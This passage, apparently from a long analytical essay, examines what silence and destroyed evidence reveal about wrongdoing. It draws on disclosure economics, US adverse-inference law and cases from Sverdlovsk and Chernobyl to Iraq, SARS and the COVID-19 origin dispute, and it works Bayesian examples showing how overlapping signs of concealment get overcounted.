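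Much of the new inquiry concerned the "FOIA lady", an NIH records officer named Moore. Her lawyer, Vigen (2024), reminded the subcommittee that Morens had testified under oath that she gave him no advice about avoiding FOIA and that his email claiming otherwise was a joke. Morens was already a poor witness, and his later plea further damaged his credibility because he had in fact been evading FOIA. But he might still have invented her help to amuse Daszak. Moore had little chance of clearing herself, because the best evidence in her favour was the testimony of Morens, who had boasted of deleting emails.

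Fauci had a similar problem. Pielke's *The NIH EcoHealth Alliance Cover* highlights an October 2021 email in which Morens told Daszak that Fauci and Francis Collins, the NIH director, were trying to "protect" him. Morens may have been reporting something he had heard or reassuring a worried friend. An official record might have shown which, but Morens had moved the discussion to a private account to avoid creating one.

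The scheme also damaged the case for a natural origin, which Morens was trying to defend, because readers now know that he discussed his medical journal commentary with Daszak as a way to earn two bottles of wine. The commentary may still have contained good arguments, and many scientists with no connection to EcoHealth reached the same conclusion.

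## What courts and economists infer from silence and missing evidence

When Morens hid his emails and Fauci refused to answer senators' questions, critics assumed the worst about both men. Economists have studied when silence justifies that conclusion, and American judges have had to decide when a jury may draw it from a missing file or an unanswered question.

### Why silence might mean the worst

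In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers would volunteer even unflattering facts about their goods. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, summarises the reasoning, which assumes that sellers can keep quiet but cannot lie, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

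Suppose sellers of used cars know what their cars are worth, from 0 for a wreck to 1 for a perfect car, with every value equally likely. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would offer the average, 0.5. Anyone with a car worth more than 0.5 would then do better by showing an inspection report. Buyers would realise that the sellers still silent had cars worth between 0 and 0.5, and would offer 0.25. Sellers with cars worth more than 0.25 would then disclose too, the offer would fall to 0.125, and so on until buyers assumed that any silent seller had a wreck. Economists call this unravelling.

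People reason the same way when they say that an innocent ministry would have opened its files. If the argument held for institutions, a hospital with a mediocre safety record would publish that record to avoid being mistaken for a dangerous hospital.

In practice, sellers often keep quiet and get away with it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. He argued that outsiders often don't know whether a manager has any information. A manager with nothing to disclose cannot prove it, so one with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed.

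Suppose that half of the sellers have no inspection report, and that those who have one disclose it only if the car is worth more than some threshold *t*. *The Kind of Silence* (2022), a paper on disclosure in financial markets, gives the condition that fixes the threshold: a manager whose information is worth exactly *t* must be indifferent between disclosing it and withholding it. That means buyers must also value a silent seller's car at *t*. The silent sellers are those with no report, whose cars average 0.5, and those hiding a report, whose cars average *t*/2. For every seller in the first group there are *t* sellers in the second, so

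*t* = (0.5 + *t* × *t*/2) ÷ (1 + *t*)

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* = 1, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers whose reports show a value below 0.41 stay silent, and buyers still offer them 0.41. Only 29% of the silent sellers are hiding a report. The result depends on how likely sellers are to have a report.

| Chance that a seller has evidence | Sellers disclose only above | Share of silent sellers hiding something |
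|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Anyone interpreting an institution's silence should therefore ask whether the institution is likely to know the answer. In the first days of January 2020, Chinese health officials probably did not know where the new virus had come from, so their silence about its origin belongs near the top of the table. If the government later tested the Wuhan institute's staff for exposure, as American intelligence reported, its silence about the results belongs near the bottom.

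Reputation also matters, because silence from a normally candid institution usually means it has no news. *The Kind of Silence* also considers managers who follow the threshold strategy only part of the time. Suppose that sellers in the 50% example hid bad news only half the times when hiding it would benefit them. Buyers would then value a silent seller's car at 0.45, and only 18% of silent sellers would be hiding something.

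A discovered cover-up is different, because the observer knows there was something to hide. If the buyer in the original 50% example catches the seller shredding a report, the buyer can rule out the innocent explanation that no report existed. The car must be worth less than 0.41, and such cars are worth about 0.21 on average, so the buyer should cut the offer in half.

That is enough for a car buyer but not for someone investigating an institution, because a shredded file may have recorded something embarrassing other than the suspected wrongdoing.

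### Costs and careers

Unravelling also breaks down if disclosure harms the discloser. A company might give away a trade secret, or a government might expose an intelligence source. In the 50% example, a disclosure cost of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.41 to about 0.52, so even a seller with slightly better than average news keeps quiet.

The model also treats the seller as one person. In an institution, the official who decides whether to disclose may face a career risk that the institution does not share, as Chinese officials did during the SARS outbreak. Fear of that risk works like a disclosure cost and can keep an institution silent even about facts that would help it. Outsiders who consider only what the institution stood to gain from openness will therefore treat its silence as stronger evidence of bad news than it is.

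### How people read silence in an experiment

Finally, unravelling requires an audience that is suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not revealed. The researchers also asked senders how they believed receivers would act, and asked receivers what they believed about the information senders had kept back.

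Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted those reactions correctly. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when they had no repeated feedback about what it had concealed. Their actions matched their stated beliefs, so they had misjudged what silence meant rather than failed to act on their suspicions.

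A minority of trusting buyers can be enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose every seller has a report, but a third of buyers infer nothing from silence and still offer 0.5. If a silent seller can expect the average of what all buyers would offer, every seller whose car is worth less than 0.25 will keep quiet.

People who follow official secrecy seldom get the feedback that the receivers lacked. The Sverdlovsk autopsy findings took 13 years to come out, and the origin of COVID-19 is still unknown. But the receivers had to interpret a lack of information, whereas newspaper readers usually hear about concealment after a journalist has exposed it and called it a scandal. The experiment therefore does not show that the public is too lenient towards cover-ups, and newspaper readers could easily be too harsh.

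### Lost evidence in American courts

American courts let juries draw a version of the economists' inference. Parties to a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence once the suit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. If a party loses or destroys such evidence, the judge can sometimes tell the jury that it may infer the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

Federal appeals courts used to disagree about whether losing evidence through negligence was enough to justify an inference against a party. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature, several held that it was, while most of the others required bad faith. In December 2015 an amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure settled this for electronic records. The rule applies if a party lost a record it should have kept because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the record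 cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to remedy it, such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the missing record. But the judge can tell the jury that it may assume the record was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the record.

The committee behind the amendment reasoned that losing evidence suggests it was harmful only if someone deliberately destroyed it to keep it out of court. People who do that presumably think the evidence will hurt them, but careless people lose helpful files as easily as harmful ones. A careless loss therefore has a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. By that reasoning, nobody should draw an adverse inference from Iowa State University's destruction of its anthrax, which the university carried out for security reasons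 after consulting the FBI.

Intent is hard to prove, as the Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) illustrates. The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, saying they beat him and tased him twice while he lay face down. The officer with the taser said he first fired while Hoffer was struggling with two other officers. He testified that each use of the taser produced a video, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that at the police station she heard another officer, who was holding a USB drive, say, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did."

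The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could assume the missing video was unfavourable to the police, and the jury found for the officers. The judge doubted that the video had ever existed, because the taser's log showed only one use during the arrest. He also thought the officers had not tried to cover anything up, since they admitted using the taser twice. That second reason is weak, because the two sides disagreed about what Hoffer was doing when the officer first fired, and a video could have settled that. The doubt about whether the video existed is a better reason. The appeals court upheld the decision, holding that Hoffer had to show that deliberate destruction was more likely than not.

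The Second Circuit kept its older rule for evidence that is not electronic. In New York's federal courts, a carelessly lost notebook can therefore still support an inference that a carelessly deleted email cannot, even though carelessness is no better evidence of the notebook's contents than of the email's.

Courts also penalise lost evidence for reasons that do not depend on what it contained. The Judicature article quotes a 2013 ruling that such penalties should deter destruction, restore the injured side's position, and place the risk of a wrong verdict on whoever created that risk. In an earlier case the article describes, a plaintiff suing General Motors destroyed the car at issue, perhaps through negligence, before the company could examine it. The court held that the plaintiff's case should fail whatever the intent, because General Motors could no longer defend itself.

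### When the CIA destroyed its files

The Central Intelligence Agency's drug experiments are a test case for applying the adverse inference to a very secretive institution. Under a programme called MKULTRA, the agency gave LSD and other drugs to people, some of whom did not know they were taking part. CIA director Richard Helms and MKULTRA chief Sidney Gottlieb destroyed most of the programme's records in 1973, according to the National Security Archive.

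Stanley Glickman later sued, alleging that Gottlieb had secretly drugged him in 1952. After Glickman died, Gloria Kronisch continued the case as executrix of his estate. Lobster's *Justice Delayed* reports that the Second Circuit, in *Kronisch v. United States* (1998), thought jurors might reasonably conclude from the destruction of the files that Gottlieb had given Glickman LSD.

That inference is weak as a matter of probability. Helms and Gottlieb had strong reason to destroy the files even if Gottlieb had never met Glickman, because the files recorded experiments on many other people. Their destruction is good evidence that the files would have embarrassed the CIA, but it reveals little about Glickman.

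The ruling is easier to defend as a way of sharing out risk. The CIA had destroyed records that might have proved or disproved the estate's case, and it would have been unfair to let the agency benefit from their absence. The Second Circuit acknowledged such aims in the same case, warning that too strict a standard of proof could undermine the "prophylactic and punitive purposes" of the inference. It repeated the warning in Hoffer's case.

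### When silence counts against someone

American law treats a person's refusal to speak differently in criminal and civil cases. The criminal rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griffin v. California* (1965). Griffin did not testify about his guilt at his murder trial, although evidence placed him with the victim in the alley where she died. The prosecutor told jurors that "if anybody would know, this defendant would know". The judge also told them they could hold his silence about facts within his knowledge against him. They convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that neither a prosecutor nor a judge may suggest to jurors that a defendant's silence is evidence of guilt.

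The court gave two reasons. The first was that innocent people may stay silent because they are too nervous to testify well or fear that the prosecution will bring up their old convictions. The second was that the US Constitution says nobody can be forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case, and using silence as evidence would penalize people for exercising that right.

*Adverse Inferences from Silence*, a report critical of restrictions on such inferences, argues that a defendant's failure to answer accusations is "rationally relevant" to guilt, and that ignoring it impedes the search for truth. That may be true in many trials, but a court can consider silence evidence and still forbid its use, because the state should not punish people for exercising a constitutional protection.

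The rule is looser in civil cases, where courts may draw adverse inferences from a party's refusal to answer evidence against them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) concerned a Rhode Island prisoner whom officers had accused of inciting a disturbance. Officials told Palmigiano that he could remain silent at his disciplinary hearing but that they would hold it against him. He said nothing, and they put him in punitive segregation for 30 days. The Court allowed this, citing the civil rule, but stressed that under Rhode Island's rules, silence alone could not justify punishment. It distinguished earlier cases in which states had treated a refusal to testify as a final admission of guilt and automatically sacked employees or cancelled contracts.

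Justice William Brennan dissented on this point, arguing that any such inference penalised the prisoner for using his right. He also quoted an earlier ruling that the right protects innocent people who might be "ensnared by ambiguous circumstances". Fauci could make the same argument about his refusal to testify, which came after prosecutors charged his former adviser.

The majority in *Baxter* relied on a test from a standard legal treatise, which asks whether it would have been natural for the person to speak. This amounts to asking how often an innocent person in the same position would stay silent. The test also works for institutions, if the observer has a realistic idea of what is natural for them. An American hospital would naturally answer a false claim that it had poisoned its patients, while a Soviet ministry, under the secrecy rules that Vladimirov described, would naturally have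 said nothing about an avalanche.

### Presuming guilt after a cover-up

Some people who argue about the origin of COVID-19 want to go further than the courts. They propose that investigators presume guilt after any cover-up, so that people who are unsure whether they caused a disaster have a reason to cooperate.

A simple example shows that the incentive is real. Suppose the penalty for causing an outbreak is 100 units, and an open investigation would certainly identify a guilty laboratory. Any laboratory investigated, guilty or innocent, would also suffer 8 units of embarrassment. If a laboratory destroys its records, nobody can prove that it caused the outbreak, but it has a 50% chance of being caught destroying them. The table compares a mild penalty of 10 for concealment with a presumption of guilt, which raises that penalty to 100.

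| Laboratory | Expected cost of cooperating | Cost of hiding, mild penalty | Cost of hiding, presumed guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it is innocent | 8 | 5 | 50 |
| Thinks there is a 10% chance it is guilty | 18 | 5 | 50 |
| Knows it is guilty | 108 | 5 | 50 |

All three laboratories hide their records under the mild penalty, but only the one that knows it is guilty still hides them under the presumption. If everybody responded this way, the presumption itself would make concealment excellent evidence of guilt.

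But people often conceal things without making this calculation. Some follow a standing secrecy rule, and some are junior staff protecting themselves without telling the director. Suppose every guilty laboratory hid its records, but one in five innocent ones did too. If a laboratory had a 20% chance of being guilty before anyone discovered concealment, the discovery would raise that chance to only 56%, so presuming guilt would be wrong 44% of the time.

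The proposal combines two separate questions, what investigators should believe and how they should punish. The laboratories in the example respond only to the penalty, so investigators could impose it for concealment alone and keep an open mind about the outbreak. Some supporters prefer this version, in which destroying evidence of a wrong carries roughly the same penalty as the wrong itself. American prosecutors already separate the two questions, though with a much lighter penalty. Morens pleaded guilty to conspiring to hide records, and prosecutors did not have to establish where the virus came from.

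Keeping the questions separate also prevents practical mistakes. If governments presumed a laboratory leak because China had hidden evidence, they might tighten laboratory safety but neglect the wildlife trade, which could start the next outbreak even if this one began in a laboratory.

The penalty also does not have to match the suspected wrong. In the example, a penalty of 40 makes the expected penalty for hiding 20, which is enough to persuade both the innocent laboratory and the unsure one to cooperate. Even a penalty of 100 does not persuade the guilty one. Punishing someone who shredded a safety log as though they had killed millions would be far harsher but produce little extra honesty.

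### How harsh penalties can backfire

Heavier penalties for concealment can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017) studied sellers who must pay damages if someone catches them withholding information. He found that as the damages rose, or as detection became more likely, sellers disclosed less often.

This surprising result can arise because buyers who expect compensation if a seller has deceived them will offer more for a car with no report. Sellers then earn more by staying silent, so more of them do. In the 50% example, if expected damages, after allowing for the chance of detection, equal half of what buyers overpay, the threshold for disclosure rises from 0.41 to about 0.45. In this simplified version, however, the effect disappears once expected damages exceed the whole overpayment, because hiding then costs more than it gains. The effect also depends on compensation, which the public seldom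 gets from a government that has misled it.

Another way of avoiding the penalty applies more directly to institutions. Dye points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability by never acquiring the information. A laboratory that feared a heavy penalty for hiding a failed safety test might stop testing. Investigators would then find no evidence of destroyed records, and the laboratory would be more dangerous.

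Officials can also respond to harsher penalties by hiding things more thoroughly. In the earlier model of the SARS cover-up, an official would lose 10 units by reporting an outbreak and 30 if caught hiding it, with a 20% chance of getting caught. Doubling the penalty to 60 raises the expected loss for hiding from 6 to 12, so the official reports the outbreak. But if the official reacts by destroying more evidence and cuts the chance of detection to 10%, the expected loss falls back to 6, and hiding the outbreak is again the better choice for the official.

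An official who has already hidden the outbreak is in a worse position, much as Iraq was when each admission exposed earlier lies. Confessing would bring the full penalty of 60, while continuing to hide the outbreak carries an expected loss of only 12. Reducing the penalty for voluntary confession to 11 would make confessing the better choice, but a late confession would still bring a greater loss than the 10 units for an honest report at the start. The offer would have to end before investigators were close to discovering the outbreak, or officials would hide every outbreak and confess only when they were about to be caught.

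## How to tell concealment from wrongdoing: the cases compared

An outsider who discovers a cover-up can compare it with earlier ones that investigators have explained. The table treats COVID-19 as a single case but lists the two SARS outbreaks separately, because Chinese officials hid the first and mostly disclosed the second.

| Case | Suspected wrong | What people hid or destroyed | Who did it | Probable motive | Outcome | Decisive evidence |
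|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax leak from a military laboratory | Medical records, the airborne route of infection | KGB, health officials, the military | Protecting a banned weapons programme | Leak confirmed, weapons accident very likely | Autopsy tissue, interviews, wind records, insiders' testimony |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Faulty reactor design | The control-rod defect | The design institutes and their ministries | Avoiding blame | Defect confirmed, operators also at fault | Plant data, design files, letters from before the accident |
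| Iraq, 1991–2003 | A secret arsenal | Past programmes, records of destroyed weapons | Hussein Kamel, officials, scientists | Earlier lies, fear of Saddam, fear of spies | No stockpile or active programme | Searches and interrogations after the invasion |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Murder by someone with access to a laboratory | Iowa State's cultures; perhaps the true contents of a flask | Iowa State; perhaps Bruce Ivins | Cost of guards; perhaps fear of suspicion | Iowa State very probably innocent; FBI blamed Ivins, who died before trial | Genetic tests and a duplicate sample, never tested in court |
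| SARS, 2003 | None beyond a false patient count | The number of patients | Local officials, the health ministry, the army | Careers, a quiet legislative session | Natural outbreak | Infected market animals; a surgeon's telephone calls exposed the count |
| SARS, 2004 | Escape from a Beijing laboratory | Little; perhaps two earlier illnesses | Perhaps the institute's managers | Unknown | Escape confirmed | Patients' links to the institute, a matching virus strain |
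| COVID-19 | Laboratory accident in Wuhan | Samples, market data, laboratory records; American emails | Chinese authorities; David Morens | Control of information, the wildlife trade; a friend's grant | Unresolved | None yet |

People concealed things both where the suspicion was true and where it was false, so the bare fact of a cover-up does little to separate these cases. Its details may do better, if guilty people who hide things behave differently from innocent people who hide things:

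Bayes factor of a detail = chance of the detail if guilty and hiding something ÷ chance of it if innocent and hiding something

Both halves of the fraction assume concealment, so an analyst who has already counted the cover-up itself does not count it again.

### What the concealers knew

Dates are a sensible place to start, because people cannot hide a wrong they do not know about. In January 2003, Guangdong officials treated a report on SARS as top secret before anyone had identified the virus. Their secrecy could not have been a sign that they knew of a laboratory accident, and there had not been one.

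The same reasoning could have misled an outsider looking at Sverdlovsk. Soviet censors had suppressed news of disasters for decades, so all the early secrecy could have been attributed to habit. But some people in the military probably knew what had happened. PBS repeats Ken Alibek's account that staff at Compound 19 realised their mistake with the filter shortly afterwards. According to Dawn, the military told hospital officials only to prepare for an outbreak of some infectious disease. If that warning came before the first patients did, whoever gave it knew about the leak. Investigators therefore have to ask the question about dates separately for each person, because the same silence can involve both a censor who knows nothing and a commander who knows what happened.

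It also helps to know whether leaders ordered the concealment. The Soviet Council of Ministers, which ordered the Sverdlovsk files destroyed in 1990, had good reason to know what was at stake. In Iraq, much of the later concealment was local. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said in a lecture that Saddam's ministers spent hours pleading with their own staff to cooperate with the inspectors, sometimes without success. Some people hid centrifuge designs and other valuable documents, even in their gardens, because they hoped to profit from them or were waiting for the regime to fall. An inspector who dug up such a document would naturally have taken it as proof of a state programme.

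Local concealment does not clear anyone, though. Meselson suspects, for example, that the lie about Sverdlovsk began with the staff of Compound 19. A central order does not prove guilt either, as China's national order of 3 January 2020 shows. Knowing where an order came from mainly helps an outsider decide whose knowledge and fears to consider.

### What they chose to hide

We would expect someone hiding a particular wrong to be selective, and someone who simply dislikes scrutiny to hide anything embarrassing. Chernobyl fits the first pattern well. The Soviet delegation admitted the steam effect but left out the control rods, though embarrassment would have been a reason to leave out both.

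Selective hiding was misleading in Iraq. In late 2002, officials reportedly collected 16 boxes of documents on exactly the subjects the inspectors were asking about, yet Iraq had no arsenal. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, a blog post that quotes a book on the subject, explains such hiding as a cheater's dilemma. Its example is a filament-winding machine, which can make centrifuge parts. The inspectors seemed to have forgotten the machine, and admitting to it then would only have raised new questions. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led Iraq's nuclear weapons work, said, "One cover-up led to another, and another". Selective hiding can mislead because the papers that would expose an old wrong are often the same ones that would expose a current one.

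Even an apparently obvious case of selective hiding can be a misinterpretation. For example, Powell misread an intercepted order about nerve agents, according to a military study that the Arms Control Association described.

A guilty institution should want people to see any evidence for an innocent explanation, so one that hides such evidence probably has a reason for secrecy other than guilt. Iraq destroyed records that could have shown its weapons were gone, and Rihab Taha's staff concealed a place where they had dumped anthrax. A government protecting weapons it still had would have wanted to publicize those disposals.

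But outsiders may be wrong about what the hidden evidence contains. Someone who assumed the destroyed Sverdlovsk files supported the tainted-meat story could have concluded that the Soviet government was hiding evidence of its own innocence.

Before using this test, an outsider needs independent proof of which explanation the hidden evidence supports. Such proof exists for some of the Wuhan market evidence. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* notes that the virologist Edward Holmes had travel photographs of raccoon dogs at the Huanan market, although Chinese officials had denied that the animals were sold there. Outsiders have no comparable proof of what the blood tests on the Wuhan institute's staff showed. Even for the market evidence, the test is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese government does not regard a market origin as innocent and might have hidden evidence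 of one even if the virus had leaked from the lab.

Going after other people's copies takes more effort than destroying one's own, and suggests that the institution is worried about what they contain. Iowa State burned its own anthrax cultures but was content for a national repository to keep related genetic material, while the KGB collected records from hospitals and from Viktor Romanenko's office. This test classifies both cases correctly, but it could have misclassified SARS. China CDC's monopoly on samples in 2003 could have looked like an attempt to round up a virus that came from a laboratory, but the virus had come from animals.

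### False stories and old habits

A detailed false account usually requires somebody to know which facts it must explain, while silence takes little planning. The Soviet doctors' story about contaminated feed, cattle carcasses and a ceramics factory fits that pattern. But the authorities took precautions that did not fit the story. Meselson and colleagues found that the authorities had washed trees and buildings and asphalted several unpaved streets in the affected district. Asphalt can seal in contaminated dust, but it doesn't protect people from contaminated meat.

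Beijing hospitals staged one of the most elaborate deceptions in any of these cases by driving SARS patients around in ambulances, yet they were hiding a natural outbreak. They lied about how many people were ill but told no false story about where the disease came from. A lie about the cause is more revealing than a lie about the damage, but a false account of the cause can also be a mistake. China CDC's chief virologist seems simply to have been wrong when he blamed SARS on chlamydia.

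In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, a guide to weighing evidence about single historical cases, Fairfield and Charman (2017) recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular source made a statement, then asking how likely the source was to make it under each hypothesis. Beijing's claim that COVID-19 arrived on frozen goods would have been convenient whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak or an outbreak at the market, so it favours neither explanation.

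The most direct way to estimate the base rate of concealment is to look at how an institution behaves when it is innocent. American analysts did too little of this in Iraq. The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the agency's admission that its analysts had failed to see the issue "through an Iraqi prism". Seen that way, the closed palaces were weak evidence of weapons, because Saddam feared a coup and so had another reason to keep them closed.

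A habit of secrecy isn't evidence of innocence either. The Soviet government was habitually secretive, but its secrecy about Sverdlovsk in 1979 did conceal wrongdoing.

An institution's past behaviour can also support either interpretation. China covered up SARS in 2003, so its early secrecy about COVID-19 is unsurprising. But in 2004 it promptly reported a laboratory escape and let WHO investigators into the institute involved. Compared with that response, its refusal to open the Wuhan laboratories looks more suspicious. The comparison is imperfect, because officials had little hope of hiding the 2004 escape. A fair comparison would involve the same institution facing a similar chance of getting caught.

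### Scoring a cover-up

Giving each of these answers a Bayes factor and multiplying them can mislead. Suppose an outbreak begins near a laboratory in a secretive country, and outsiders initially think there is a 20% chance that an accident there caused it. They then learn that officials seized the laboratory's files, collected copies from its partners, forbade its staff to speak and published a false account of the outbreak.

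A single instruction from the ministry to keep the laboratory out of the news could explain all four. Suppose that the ministry would give this instruction 90% of the time after an accident and 30% of the time if there had been none. Suppose also that each sign appears 90% of the time if the ministry gave the instruction and 20% of the time if it did not, whatever caused the outbreak. The chance of seeing any one sign is then

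after an accident: (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.83

without an accident: (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41

Each sign on its own has a Bayes factor of about 2. An analyst who multiplies all four gets a factor of nearly 17, which raises the probability of an accident from 20% to 81%.

That is far too high. The first sign already makes it likely that the ministry gave the instruction, and if it did, the other three are hardly surprising. The correct calculation uses the chance of seeing all four together:

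after an accident: (0.9 × 0.9⁴) + (0.1 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.591

without an accident: (0.3 × 0.9⁴) + (0.7 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.198

The combined factor is only about 3, and the probability of an accident rises to 43%. The table adds the signs one at a time.

| Sign | Factor on its own | Factor given the earlier signs | Probability if multiplied | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials seized the files | 2.02 | 2.02 | 34% | 34% |
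| They collected partners' copies | 2.02 | 1.34 | 51% | 40% |
| They forbade staff to speak | 2.02 | 1.08 | 67% | 42% |
| They published a false account | 2.02 | 1.02 | 81% | 43% |

Fairfield and Charman's general rule is to judge each piece of evidence in light of the hypothesis and the evidence already counted. Pieces of evidence can overlap even if neither caused the other. In their example, a newspaper prints a story in May and an informant tells a researcher the same story in December. The interview cannot have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent reports. The order in which the analyst considers the evidence does not affect the final answer.

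In the example, the four signs matter only because they suggest that the ministry gave the instruction. The ministry is three times as likely to give it after an accident as without one (0.9 ÷ 0.3), so the combined factor cannot exceed 3, however many signs with the same cause are added. If the instruction was a standing rule from years before the outbreak, it was in force whether or not there was an accident, so all four signs together would leave the probability of an accident at 20%. An analyst should therefore find out when the instruction was given before scoring anything else.

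Fairfield and Charman prefer to measure evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor, because people judge uncertainty, like loudness, better on a logarithmic scale. They suggest about 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000, for decisive evidence. The four signs fall well short of that, at under 5 decibels when combined correctly and about 12 when mistakenly multiplied.

They also warn against comparing a hypothesis simply with its negation. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is much weaker evidence if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it than if the only other suspect is a stranger. Calling a laboratory "innocent" is similarly vague. Suppose that half of all innocent laboratories have poor safety records, and that the ministry would protect those 55% of the time but the careful ones only 5%. The average is the 30% used above.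 An outsider who learns that this laboratory had a poor record should compare 90% with 55%, which lowers the ceiling from 3 to about 1.6. The poor record also raises the starting odds of an accident.

Evidence would be much stronger if the ministry's instruction could not have produced it. Suppose a hospital abroad had stored blood taken from a member of the laboratory's staff before the outbreak, and the blood tested positive for antibodies. If that result were ten times as likely with an accident as without one, it would raise the probability of an accident from 43% to 88%.

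### Evidence the concealers did not control

In the settled cases, investigators learned more from this kind of evidence than from working out why people had hidden things. Outsiders argued about Soviet motives at Sverdlovsk for more than a decade, but preserved tissue, families' memories and wind readings stored in Colorado showed where the anthrax had come from. Paul Keim's duplicate showed that Ivins had once submitted a matching sample. Jiang Yanyong disproved Beijing's patient count by telephoning other hospitals.

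Evidence that many people hold is hard to suppress. Suppose a censor can find and remove any one set of evidence 90% of the time. If the only proof is in a ministry archive, the censor succeeds 90% of the time. If five unconnected people each have enough to prove the case, the censor suppresses all five sets only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. The advantage of numbers disappears if all five people obey the same order or fear the same official. Taha's staff all knew about the dumped anthrax, but none told the inspectors while Saddam was in power.

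Investigators can also use independent evidence to check records that the concealer supplied. The list of Sverdlovsk's dead came from KGB files, so the KGB could have left people off it. Meselson and colleagues compared it with sources that the KGB had not compiled. Pathologists had diagnosed anthrax at autopsy in 42 people, and all but one, an unidentified man, were on the list. Surviving hospital lists named 48 people who had died, and 46 of them were on the KGB's list.

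If the KGB had left one victim in five off its list at random, the chance of finding no more than one gap among the 42 autopsies would have been about 1 in 1,000. The list was therefore probably close to complete, at least for people who died in the city's hospitals. The comparison would have missed any victims whom the military treated and buried separately.

Records made before there was anything to hide are especially useful. According to *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, outsiders know which animals the Huanan market sold because a Chinese researcher had been documenting them for an unrelated project on tick-borne diseases. They also have a catalogue of the Wuhan institute's viruses, because its staff had submitted it to a Western journal shortly before the pandemic. The journal rejected the catalogue, and no one realised what it was until years later.

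According to the post, the leaked databases contained no virus that could have become the COVID-19 virus. The databases are better evidence than a list the institute might publish today, because nobody had a reason to remove an incriminating entry when they were compiled. They are still only moderate evidence against a lab leak, because scientists preparing a catalogue for publication may leave out recent samples or ones they are still working on.

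People who are hiding something sometimes release useful evidence because they do not see what it could reveal. The Soviets did this with the Chernobyl reactor data and the names of the villages where animals had died of anthrax.

Foreign governments may hold evidence too. American intelligence agencies have records about Wuhan that Chinese officials cannot alter, but the US government decides who sees them. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports a dispute over ODNI's claim that it cannot release more of them. A retired CIA officer says the reports remained readable after redaction. If so, ODNI could probably publish more. The reports might still not settle the question, because American reports on Sverdlovsk were right about the leak but wrong about several details.

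Outside evidence often answers a narrower question than the one people care about. The map of Sverdlovsk could not show what the laboratory was making, and in Iraq even full access could not replace the records that officials had destroyed.

### Few cases, and only failed cover-ups

These seven cases are too few to show how reliable any of the tests is. Without COVID-19, six remain, and a test that answered by coin toss would have an 11% chance of classifying at least five of them correctly. With seven such tests, the chance that at least one would do so well is about 56%. The tests also came from the cases used to try them out, which makes them look better than they are. A fairer trial would apply them to cover-ups that nobody had in mind when choosing the tests.

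Successful cover-ups are missing from these cases. Suppose 100 guilty institutions hide something, and half of them hunt down every copy of the evidence. If investigators expose 20% of the thorough institutions and 80% of the careless ones, they will find 10 thorough cover-ups and 40 careless ones. Someone studying those 50 would conclude that only 20% of guilty institutions hunt for copies, when the true figure is 50%. That person would be too quick to trust an institution that had left copies alone.

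The same problem affects the case for outside evidence. Investigators could settle the Sverdlovsk case because tissue, graves and weather records had survived. If the KGB had taken the tissue as well, the case might still be open, or most people might believe the official story that tainted meat was to blame. Although the settled cases show how useful surviving evidence can be, we cannot infer from them how often it survives.

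Hindsight also affects the table's column on motives. Much of it relies on accounts from people who had reason to present themselves well, such as Iraqi scientists talking to their interrogators and Morens speaking to a judge before his sentencing.

The outcomes recorded in the table can also change. A researcher who compiled it in 1988, after the Soviet doctors had toured the United States, might well have listed Sverdlovsk as a natural outbreak that a secretive government had handled badly. The researcher would have drawn the wrong lesson from that case, and every test would have seemed to support it.
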